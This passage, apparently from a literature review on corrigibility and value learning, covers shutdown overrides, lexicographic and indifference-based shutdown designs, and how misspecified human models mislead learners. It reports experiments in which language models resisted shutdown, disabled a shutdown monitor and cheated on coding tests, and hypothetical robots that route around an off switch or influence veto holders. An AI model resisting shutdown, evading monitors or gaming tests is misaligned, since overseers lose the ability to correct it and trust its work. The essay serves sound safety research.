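Carey's robot with the mistyped plus sign might suspect a typing error if it considered why anyone would write its reward function, even if nobody had put sign errors in its prior. The function made the risky action best whatever the human wanted, so the programmers would have had no reason to let the robot learn what the human wanted or to give it a shutdown command. The rest of the robot's code would have to work well enough for it to reason this way.

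Wentworth expects such a learner to have a "basin of convergence", a set of starting points close enough to right that the learner would end up doing what people intended. Researchers might be able to measure how large the basin is and which errors the learner can recover from. The learner also doesn't have to assume that human values form a utility function, the assumption Spizzirri criticised.

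Wentworth says that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment". Designers would still need a good enough model of people and a way to direct the system at human values. And if everything is open to reinterpretation, a system that starts outside the basin has no fixed assumptions to fall back on.

Demski agreed that a learner must understand feedback as an attempt to communicate, and that recursive quantilizers did not. But a learner with a built-in model of communication might never get beyond it. In theory the learner could reinterpret the model too, since it is part of the source code, but it would have to use the model to do so, and Demski thought this would be very difficult to get right. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory of how an AI could move beyond its first model of communication.

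### Whether people can teach the higher levels

Shah doubts that people could give the feedback that Demski's design needs. When people think in the abstract, they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. For example, you might agree that a learner should always believe what people say they want, and notice an exception only when you met one.

Demski replied that the system must be able to handle feedback at any level but doesn't need it at every level. A correction to how the system learns values is also an example of a good correction, so it carries information about the level above. Some lessons, such as not manipulating people, apply directly at every level. Shah asked whether Demski would accept a limit of five levels if people proved unable to give feedback beyond that. Demski would still want the system to go further, by reasoning as if it had the feedback people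 would give with more working memory.

Shah also thinks the requirements are stronger than necessary. A way of interpreting feedback might be good enough without being open to correction at every level. If the system has learned an acceptable notion of being helpful or corrigible, "it seems like we're probably fine". Shah suspects that the noisy-choice model has succeeded simply because it treats feedback as uncertain. A system trained with a crude rule for interpreting feedback can also learn to understand people better than the rule describes them. Developers have used the noisy-choice model to train language models on human preferences, and the same method could teach a language model to look for the intention behind an instruction.

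Demski agrees that the noisy-choice model works well for current systems, but argues that it would eventually seriously mislead a much more capable one. The model implies that the option people choose most often is the one they value most. If 70 percent of people mistakenly pick the worse of two investments, a learner with enough data will become certain that people prefer the worse one.

They also disagree about how long a method has to last. Shah doesn't think people need one that works at every level of capability. They could use a method until it fails, fix it and continue. For instance, a system could fall back on a safe default outside a list of approved situations, and people could extend the list over time. Demski worries that developers may misjudge how capable a system is, especially if it has learned to imitate people and so appears less capable than it is. Shah's approach is more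 practical, and people can start with systems they can test. But it works only if people notice each failure while the system still lets them fix it, and Shah acknowledges that it would fail if a system hid its failures.

### What stays fixed

Demski's later post *Complete Feedback* restates the aim without quantilizers. It uses logical induction, a method of forming beliefs through a market in which programs called traders bet on whether statements are true. The price of a statement is the system's probability for it. Feedback is complete if the trainer can insert any trader into the market. An inserted trader can cancel out another by betting against it, so the trainer can correct any part of the system's reasoning. A system that learns only from rewards doesn't allow this, because no reward can count against the hypothesis that whatever people will reward is good.

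Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety but far from sufficient. A trader could still gain influence by manipulating people into reinforcing it, and the trainer would have to notice. The system would also need to learn which feedback is legitimate, so that it doesn't trust corrections it could get by manipulating people. A commenter added that ordinary training might work around a correction that made the system's predictions worse. Routine evidence affected W similarly when it gradually reduced the learner's doubt.

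In *Normativity* (2020), Demski describes an updating process that can revise any particular belief, including beliefs about what makes an updating process legitimate. A commenter objected that the process would still need a formal system with assumptions it couldn't revise. Demski accepts that something has to stay fixed and compares it to the hardware of a programmable computer, which is rigid but requires very few assumptions about the programs that run on it. A Bayesian learner with a prior over all programs requires more, since it can't learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose between them. Demski is aiming for something between the two.

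Both designs therefore move the uncorrectable top level without removing it. In recursive quantilizers, that level is the quantilizing rule, together with the translation of feedback in the first version and the literal reading of feedback in the second. In Wentworth's proposal, it is whatever part of the code interprets the rest as a message. Moving the level is still worthwhile if the fixed part becomes smaller, because fewer of the designers' mistakes are then permanent. However, a learner with few built-in assumptions depends heavily on where it starts. Jérémy, Shimi and Collman point out that systems that examine themselves may reach different conclusions about feedback and norms.

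The second version of recursive quantilizers comes closest to keeping every level open to correction, because people can add to the pool of feedback and restart the process from the beginning. But the system has to let them restart it, and nothing in Demski's design ensures that it will if it has spent several rounds becoming sure that they are wrong.

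## The view that deference should not depend on uncertainty

Demski's design keeps everything open to correction only if the system lets people restart it. Some researchers think that a system's willingness to stop shouldn't depend on its beliefs at all. Carey points out that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed and the system is already ignoring its operators. The button is likely to fail in those cases if it works only when the prior, the reward function and the robot's way of classifying actions are all free of serious errors. Carey would prefer a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Programmers might be able to verify such a module rigorously, even if the rest of the system contained large errors.

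### A hard override and a way round it

Carey tried the override on the robot with the mistyped plus sign. Without the override, that robot ignored shutdown orders and the game was worth −1.05. The human now orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. The robot works properly in 90 percent of games and earns 1 in each, while a faulty robot earns 0, so the game is worth 0.9 on average. The override doesn't require the robot to suspect that anything is wrong with it.

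The gain disappears if the robot can reach the risky action by a route where the override doesn't work. The faulty robot still overrates the risky action and assigns a value of 0 to being shut down, so it takes that route. The value of the game is then negative again.

Carey considered two ways to remove the incentive for the detour. One is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then robots that work properly shut down too, and the game is worth 0. The other, called utility indifference, gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected from carrying on. If the detour reduces the robot's reward even slightly, it stays on the route with the button, and the game is worth 0.9. If the detour increases its reward even slightly, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button and the human loses again.

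The module works in all these games, but the rest of the robot may have a reason to avoid it. Carey therefore wants a robot that has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even when much else about the robot is wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible but didn't build one.

### Putting the order to stop first

A designer could make obeying a shutdown order more important to the robot than anything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why a large bonus for obeying isn't enough. Suppose the bonus is 25 and each task the robot could finish by resisting is worth 10. The robot obeys if it has two tasks left, but resists if it has three. An infinite bonus would make the value of the tasks negligible, so the robot couldn't tell a good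 way of doing them from a bad one.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and considers the tasks only to break ties. The researchers proved that this robot never blocks a shutdown the human wants and never causes one the human doesn't want, however many tasks are at stake. They recommend building this priority into the robot and letting it learn only about the tasks. If it had to learn the priority from examples that didn't record whether the person wanted it to stop, it would learn whichever choice was more common in them, and would then always resist shutdown or always seek it.

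The proof assumes that the human has already given the instruction and that the robot knows what it is, so it doesn't cover what the robot might do beforehand. A robot that would always obey an order to stop, but would finish more tasks if it never received one, has a reason to make the order less likely. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an agent with a benevolent goal has this incentive if it regards the goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being overruled. It could influence the few people who hold the veto without harming anyone else.

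Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks several safeguards above the task. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, which measure whether it waits for permission, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does the task. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without permission, it loses 14 points on the first score and can gain at most 13 on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined, so it waits. Finite weights are enough because the task score has a limit.

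Nayebi proved that with suitable weights, an agent playing a single round of the off-switch game always waits, never lies and leaves the switch working. This holds even if the human makes mistakes and the two players have different information. If the agent learns the scores, its chance of breaking a rule is at most proportional to the errors in its learning and planning. But the learned scores must be nearly right in every possible situation, including ones unlike anything in training, so a badly wrong belief about what counts as deferring could still defeat the safeguard.

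The result for repeated rounds is much more restrictive because the weights must outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds. No weights satisfy the theorem's conditions unless the agent values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before, which would rule out most long-term planning.

### Removing the gain from resisting

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an existing goal and changes what the agent gains by resisting updates, meaning shutdowns or changes of goal. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one. Hudson then replaces the goal with one that scores each action by how well it would have served the old goal if the agent had refused every update, plus a small bonus for accepting updates. The agent chooses the action with the highest score now, without planning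 for later scores.

Suppose an agent wants to reach a target and has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can press a button on the way that disables the tile, but this takes time. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores might be:

| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refusing shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refusing shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accepting shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
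| Go straight there, accepting shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The last action is the best under the new goal but the worst under the old one, because the agent may never arrive. If the designers had forced the agent to accept shutdown, the agent would have pressed the button, which is the same failure as the detour in Carey's game.

Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The design also requires that interfering with the update channel leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If Carey's robot could benefit from the button's parts, it would still dismantle the button, because doing so would serve the old goal even if the robot could refuse updates without losing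 anything.

Hudson also gave the new goal to three language models as an instruction. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and said they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 percent of runs. With the new goal, they did so in 1 percent. The new goal made them accept correction but did not make them any more honest about the task. They still tried to cheat in 92 percent of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.

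### Having no preference about running longer

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs that last the same time before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer making three paperclips to making two if shutdown comes at the same time either way. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many paperclips it makes in the long one.

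In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90 percent likely) | 3 (10 percent likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10 percent likely) | 2 (90 percent likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices one column at a time and allows shutdown because that is better in both columns. It need not doubt its goal to do this, even though the goal is as bad as a paperclip maximiser's.

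The proof also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. For example, if you like all the flavours on a prize wheel equally, you won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the spin. Thornley uses this assumption to prove that the agent never resists shutdown when resisting would require it to give something up at every possible run length. Thornley thinks resisting nearly always does require this, since effort spent on it can't also go into making paperclips. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. Having several buttons would make this unlikely to matter.

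Clark's argument about managing the veto doesn't apply to this agent, because the argument assumes an agent that can rank any two outcomes. But ignoring how long it will run makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user 1 dollar honestly or steal 2 dollars, and will earn another 100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 percent to 99 percent. Honest work is therefore worth 100 dollars on average and theft only 3, but the agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

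Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a similar drawback in experiments that Cullen and colleagues ran with agents trained this way. The agents collect coins on a grid and can extend the game by pressing a button. They choose at random between long and short games, however many more coins a long game would yield. Thornley expects that agents in the real world will not choose at random, because they will face choices where any length is possible. Even then, they would pass up gains that depended on running longer.

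### Recognising a genuine order

A system built in any of these ways could stop without first working out what people value, but someone still has to specify what counts as an order to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an obedient system needs to understand shutdown, though not human values. For a simple machine, shutdown may just mean pulling the plug. A system that runs an electricity network might have to hand over control safely first, and one that has delegated its work hasn't stopped until the other agents stop too.

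Both Thornley's and Hudson's designs depend on which events the designers count as shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a robot still has a reason to avoid being hit by a car. Under that definition, the robot also has a reason to avoid someone who cuts its power without sending the signal. One of Hudson's test environments had an official and an unofficial shutdown tile, and Hudson wanted the agent to disable the unofficial one. If designers leave a shutdown method out of their definition, the agent may resist people who use it in an emergency.

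With a simple signal such as a button, whether the learner stops doesn't depend on what it believes. A button would stop the second ice cream learner whatever it thought about your embarrassment. If it had to decide whether you sincerely meant "stop", it could use its theory to explain that away too. But a button works for anyone who can reach it, and if only authorised people may press it, the system has to judge who is authorised. Hudson warns that correctable systems could come to serve private interests, and that someone must decide who may use which channels.

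Language models usually receive the order to shut down as text, which they can misread. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. This suggests that much of the resistance was confusion, and that an instruction to shut down when told is less clear than it sounds.

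Defenders of these designs reply that this is a much smaller thing to get right than human values. Thornley argues that people would need to get only one simple condition right on the first critical try, and could then retrain the agent as often as they liked. This is a good reply to the regress. The designs still contain something fixed that the system can't correct, but people can test a button by pressing it, and they have no comparable test for a theory of human values.

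The reply is weaker for the rest of the system, which must have no incentive to bypass the button. Nayebi proved that no program can determine, for every agent that someone might have modified, whether it will ever break the rules. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but an agent that passes could still break the rules later.

### The price of obeying mistaken orders

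People who base deference on uncertainty object that a system which always obeys loses the benefit of its knowledge when it knows better than the human. Carey replies that Milli and colleagues' theorem, which favours a robot that uses its own judgment, assumes the robot has correct beliefs about human values. In the example with stakes of +10 and −50, accepting every veto lost far less value when the learner's model was correct than it preserved when the model was wrong.

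Giving priority only to orders to stop has fewer drawbacks, because the system can still use its own judgment about how to do the task. The drawbacks may still be serious where stopping is dangerous, such as if the toddler could halt the self-driving car in traffic. Benavoli and colleagues compare shutdown to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe if a qualified pilot is ready to take over. They think strict priority works better for shutdown than for vaguer rules such as "do not kill". A robot that put that rule above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, since any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

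Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proved that a system can meet the standard for corrigibility in a single round and still do people more harm than good. To rule this out, Nayebi borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt. The human must order a stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and stopping must do no harm on average. Designers can't check these conditions without some view of what people value.

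Thorstad doubts that this sacrifice is necessary, because an order to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people should want to obey it. Thorstad accepts that this might fail if the agent were badly confused about human preferences, but says that those who expect such confusion need to argue for it. That is a fair demand for AI systems in general, but it gives little reassurance about a value learner with a wrong model of humans. Such a learner may care about people and still treat their objections as no evidence at all, as the second ice cream learner does.

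The two approaches can work together. Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown strict priority, but maintain that a robot must be uncertain about human preferences to defer to a fallible human about the task itself. A Robbie built this way would ask Harriet about the hotel because it wasn't sure she would like it, but would stop when she pressed the button even if it was sure she would.

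## Does more evidence remove the doubt?

More evidence can make a learner certain of a wrong model of people, or it can leave the learner's doubt unchanged. Which happens depends on what the learner's hypotheses predict about the behaviour it sees. Even if the doubt is permanent, an objection may not change the learner's conclusions.

### When every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false usually becomes certain of the one that comes closest to the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this result. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect hypothesis and grows as its predictions get worse:

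divergence = sum over outcomes of: true probability × ln(true probability / predicted probability)

Suppose people choose option A over option B 70 percent of the time. A learner has two models of people, one predicting 80 percent and the other 50 percent, and gives them even odds. The divergence is 0.028 for the 80 percent model and 0.082 for the 50 percent model. The log-odds in favour of the 80 percent model therefore grow by an average of 0.054 with each choice:

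0.7 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.054

After 100 choices, the expected log-odds are about 5.4, or odds of 224 to 1 in favor of a false model. After 1,000 choices, the odds are about 3 × 10²³ to 1. By chance, the 50 percent model is still ahead about 22 percent of the time after 100 choices, but only about 0.3 percent after 1,000.

Odds of 224 to 1 fairly compare the two models. They mislead the learner only if it treats them as a 99.6 percent chance that people choose A 80 percent of the time. If the learner had also included a 70 percent model, even with a prior of one in a million, that model would typically have become more probable than the 80 percent model after about 490 choices.

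A learner whose hypotheses are all false doesn't always settle on one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that several hypotheses can remain in contention and that the posterior may never converge. Suppose people choose A half the time, and the learner's two models predict 40 and 60 percent. The models are equally wrong, but after 100 choices, the odds are at least 25 to 1 for one or the other about half the time. After 10,000 choices, the odds are that lopsided about 94 percent of the time, although the favoured model can still change.

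*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which convergence on the closest hypothesis needs more assumptions than statisticians usually make. A value learner also acts, and its actions can affect what it sees next. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) studied such learners in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and noted that the learners' actions sometimes never converge.

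### What a catch-all hypothesis predicts

A designer who can't list every possible model might add a catch-all hypothesis to cover the rest. The statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard disagreed about this approach in a discussion published in 1962, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. Savage argued that people can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", although this hypothesis would give only a vague probability for any particular observation. Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody knows that probability, and Bayes' rule can't update the catch-all hypothesis without it.

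Savage thought the catch-all was workable if it was rather improbable, but a value learner needs it to be probable enough to affect decisions. When the learner considered an act worth +10 or −50, the rival hypothesis W needed a prior of about 10 percent for an objection to stop the act.

Designers can supply the missing number, but their choice largely determines how long the doubt lasts. Suppose the learner's specific model predicts that people choose A 80 percent of the time. A rigid catch-all might always predict 50 percent. A flexible one might start by treating every frequency from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then learn from what people choose. If the specific model and the catch-all start with even odds, and people choose A exactly as often as the first column states, the odds on the specific model become:

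| People's choices | Against the rigid catch-all | Against the flexible catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| A in 80 of 100 | 230 million to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| A in 800 of 1,000 | more than 10⁸³ to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| A in 70 of 100 | 224 to 1 | 1 to 1.9 |
| A in 700 of 1,000 | 3 × 10²³ to 1 | 1 to 60 billion |

The flexible catch-all is much better. Evidence counts against it only slowly when the specific model is right, and favors it when the specific model is wrong. But Barnard's point still holds, because someone had to define the catch-all precisely, and it allows only for errors about how often people choose A. If the specific model is right about that but wrong about what people's objections mean, the evidence still favors the specific model.

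Some philosophers would not give the catch-all a numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) developed a version of this idea, which goes back to Abner Shimony, in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. Their catch-all means only "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses". When someone thinks of a new theory, they separate it from the catch-all, and the older hypotheses keep their odds relative to one another.

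In one example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. The inspector expects 1 percent of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to 1. The inspector then wonders whether the test strips were contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give five positives, so this result is 3,125 times as likely with contaminated strips as with a careless kitchen and clean strips.

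The first ice cream learner could reconsider its evidence in the same way if someone suggested that the freezer held only vanilla. Until then, a catch-all without a number would have no probability for routine evidence to reduce, but it also wouldn't help the learner decide what to do, because the learner couldn't calculate an expected value for the case in which all its models were wrong. Its probabilities would be conditional on one of them being right. In the discussion with Savage and Barnard, the statistician E. S. Pearson suggested that people start out knowing about this condition, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it". A learner that simply maximised expected value under its specific models would also ignore the condition.

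### Behaviour that fits opposite values

In other cases, no amount of behaviour can remove the doubt. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the behaviour. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

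Suppose you always ask for chocolate ice cream. You might want chocolate and be good at getting what you want. You might want vanilla but always do the opposite of what would get it. Or you might ask for chocolate whatever you want. In general, a rational planner with reward R, an anti-rational planner with reward −R and an indifferent planner with any reward can all produce the same behaviour. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that no amount of the available evidence can distinguish the explanations. All three predict every request equally well, so updating on more requests by Bayes' rule never changes their relative odds.

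The ambiguity can lead to large losses. If rewards have upper and lower limits, then whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could cause. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example without such limits, in which the possible loss is unbounded when the learner applies what it inferred to a new environment, even though it knows that the person it watched chose perfectly.

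When several explanations fit equally well, people often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning a rational planner with reward R into an anti-rational one with −R takes only two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

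Other explanations are probably simpler than the truth. One uses an indifferent planner and needs only a record of what the person does. Another is a short program that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so that nobody ever makes a mistake. A true account would have to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

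Mindermann and Armstrong proved that these degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. Their claim that the true explanation is more complex is only a conjecture, though a plausible one. If they are right, the degenerate explanations are a bigger problem than the minus signs. Suppose each extra bit of code halves an explanation's prior probability. If the minus signs take ten bits, the anti-rational explanation is 1,024 times less probable than the rational one. But if the true explanation takes a thousand bits more than the indifferent planner, the learner will be practically certain that it is wrong, and no observed behaviour will change that.

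### What an objection means when doubt is permanent

Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad. A sensible person objects to 90 percent of bad acts and 10 percent of good ones. A contrary person does the reverse, and an indifferent person objects to half of each. All three object to half of all acts, so an objection doesn't help the learner work out which kind of person it is dealing with. It may still change what the learner believes about the act:

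P(bad | objection) = 0.9 × P(sensible) + 0.1 × P(contrary) + 0.5 × P(indifferent)

If the learner gives each kind of person a probability of one third, the act is still 50 percent likely to be bad after an objection. If it gives them 80, 10 and 10 percent, the act is 78 percent likely to be bad. More objections to other acts won't change those probabilities. The learner can therefore learn from an objection even if its doubt is permanent, but only if it starts out believing that people are more likely to be sensible than contrary.

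Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of belief a normative assumption, because the learner uses it to choose between explanations that no observation can separate. In the earlier paper's example, someone at a spelling bee makes a mistake, curses, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. Without a normative assumption, a learner can't infer anything from this behaviour about what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest treating signs of regret as evidence about a person's values, but warn that the learner shouldn't simply try to minimise regret. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

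No designer would give much weight to the idea that people always do the opposite of what they want, but less extreme ambiguities are harder to dismiss. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month in advance, expects it to take two weeks and then misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but the same behaviour would fit someone who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

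### Experiments with wrong models of people

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could work out people's biases from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people looking for rewards on a grid: a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, two that were tempted by nearby rewards, and a noisy version of each. The learner inferred the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the researchers calculated how much reward it would collect if it planned using the rewards it had inferred.

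| How the learner modelled people | Average percentage of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they choose perfectly | 67.0 |
| Assumed the noisy-choice model | 79.7 |
| Learned their biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned their biases, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4 |
| Learned their biases without that starting point | 2.6 |

When the simulated people followed the noisy-choice model but were assumed to choose perfectly, the learner got only 8.5 percent of the maximum. Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but it required a neural network that could only approximate how people plan. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact model got 98 percent and the network got about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from the approximation outweighed the gain from learning the biases.

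The score of 2.6 percent shows why a learner needs a normative assumption. Without the near-perfect starting point, the learner had no basis for deciding whether people's behaviour came from their rewards or their biases. It still predicted behaviour better than the other versions, getting 72 percent of the perfect planner's moves right on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that began from a near-perfect planner. A test of fit would therefore have favoured the learner that had inferred almost nothing useful about people's values.

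*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the harm done by people's biases with the harm done by ignoring them. When the learner knew which bias a simulated person had, the bias sometimes helped it infer what they wanted. Its results were much worse when it always assumed the noisy-choice model, with β = 10, and this mattered far more than which bias the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes noisy choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

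How accurate does the human model need to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error can be enough to produce a very wrong reward function when people choose from a continuous range of actions. But their proof relies on a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to see. They consider this unlikely in practice and proved a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their values:

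expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the human model from real behaviour

The measure is again Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations people actually reach. The constant c is larger when the evidence distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. Halving the model's divergence halves the upper limit on the expected error.

Hong and colleagues also had 10 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. As the model became more like the real players, the learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

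That is good evidence that better human models help, but the task was easy because the learner had to infer only the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data were sufficient to identify it. Their result therefore doesn't cover cases like the second ice cream learner, where a false theory about embarrassment explains your requests as well as the truth does. They also measured the error in the reward rather than its consequences, and in some environments a small error can lead to very bad decisions.

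### What later work has added

Later work has clarified which kinds of doubt more evidence can remove. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for which errors several popular models of human behavior can tolerate. It concludes that eliminating both ambiguity and misspecification will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

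Watching people in a different environment can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, if there is only one road to someone's office, their route doesn't show whether they prefer quiet streets, but watching them choose between several roads might. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that chooses which environments to watch an expert in. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. The paper also proves that after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

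The proof assumes that the expert follows the noisy-choice rule and that the learner knows β. If either assumption is wrong, the guarantee includes an additional error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of what the learner assumed to be optimal. More demonstrations from the same expert don't remove this error.

People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who gradually gets better at choosing. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss per choice eventually falls to zero, it can learn at most which option is best. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers reveals that they like thrillers most, but not whether they also like comedies or can't stand them. The paper proves that the observer can also estimate how much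 the person values each option if the person's choices follow the noisy-choice model and their opinions become accurate over time.

This matters for deference because whether a learner should ask depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on which option people prefer. If a bad act might do either 1 or 50 units of harm, the learner can't determine whether asking is worthwhile.

Two hypotheses can also fit everything a learner has seen but make different predictions about a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for people observing an AI system, and the same reasoning applies to a learner observing people whose choices follow an internal model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical system has learned how well two treatments work and is then used for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood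 pressure. Two internal models match all the earlier data, but for these patients, one gives the first treatment an expected value of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.4.

No number of ordinary patients would remove an observer's doubt about which model the system uses, but the system's first choice for a patient on the new drug could. A value learner's doubt could work the same way if its hypotheses agreed about everyday behaviour but disagreed about what an objection meant.

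### Making the doubt last

With more evidence, the learner would come to consider W, the rival hypothesis in the example with stakes of +10 and −50, unlikely, even if W predicted everyday behaviour perfectly. W implies that people object to 50 percent of acts, whereas the learner's main model, M, implies 30.6 percent. If M's figure is right, the odds on W fall by an average of about 7 percent each time the learner sees whether someone objects to a new act. After 50 acts, the probability of W would typically have fallen from 30 percent to about 1 percent.

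A more durable rival would also match M's prediction of how often people object. Suppose this rival says that half of all acts are bad, and that people object to 56.2 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones. People would then object to 30.6 percent of all acts, as M predicts. If the learner gives this rival a probability of 30 percent, an objection lowers the act's expected value to −7.8, so the learner stops. If nobody objects, the expected value is +4.3 and the learner goes ahead. The rival's probability stays at 30 percent however many lunches and objections the learner sees.

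Evidence about which acts turned out badly could, and should, still change that probability. If the acts people objected to were mostly harmless, the learner would have good reason to trust M. But to recognise harm, the learner needs some idea of what people value. If it gets that idea from M, it may count every act that M approved of as a success.

The designers also have to decide whether an objection should increase or reduce the learner's doubt about its inference procedure. A rival model with the two rates swapped would fit the same behaviour equally well, but in that model an objection would reduce the doubt. Only a normative assumption can rule that model out.

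Even if the learner considers the right rival to its inference procedure, it has reason to ask people only while it is unsure how they will answer. Once it can predict every objection, Yudkowsky's dilemma returns, because the learner has no reason to ask and so might never discover that one of its predictions was wrong.

Designers would also have to update the rival whenever the learner improved M, or routine evidence would start to favour M again. And they would have to choose which part of M to keep in doubt. A rival that differs from M only about the act and people's objections wouldn't have helped Carey's robot, because the robot's error was a mistyped sign in its reward function.

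## Is an endless hierarchy of doubts harmful?

A learner that doubts its model of people could also doubt how it weighs that doubt, and so on without end. Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about this regress long before anyone designed a value learner, and they have three objections to it. The doubts might wear away all confidence, or they might keep an agent from ever reaching a decision. Or the agent might reach a decision that depends on an assumption at the top of the hierarchy, which it never examined.

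### Hume's regress

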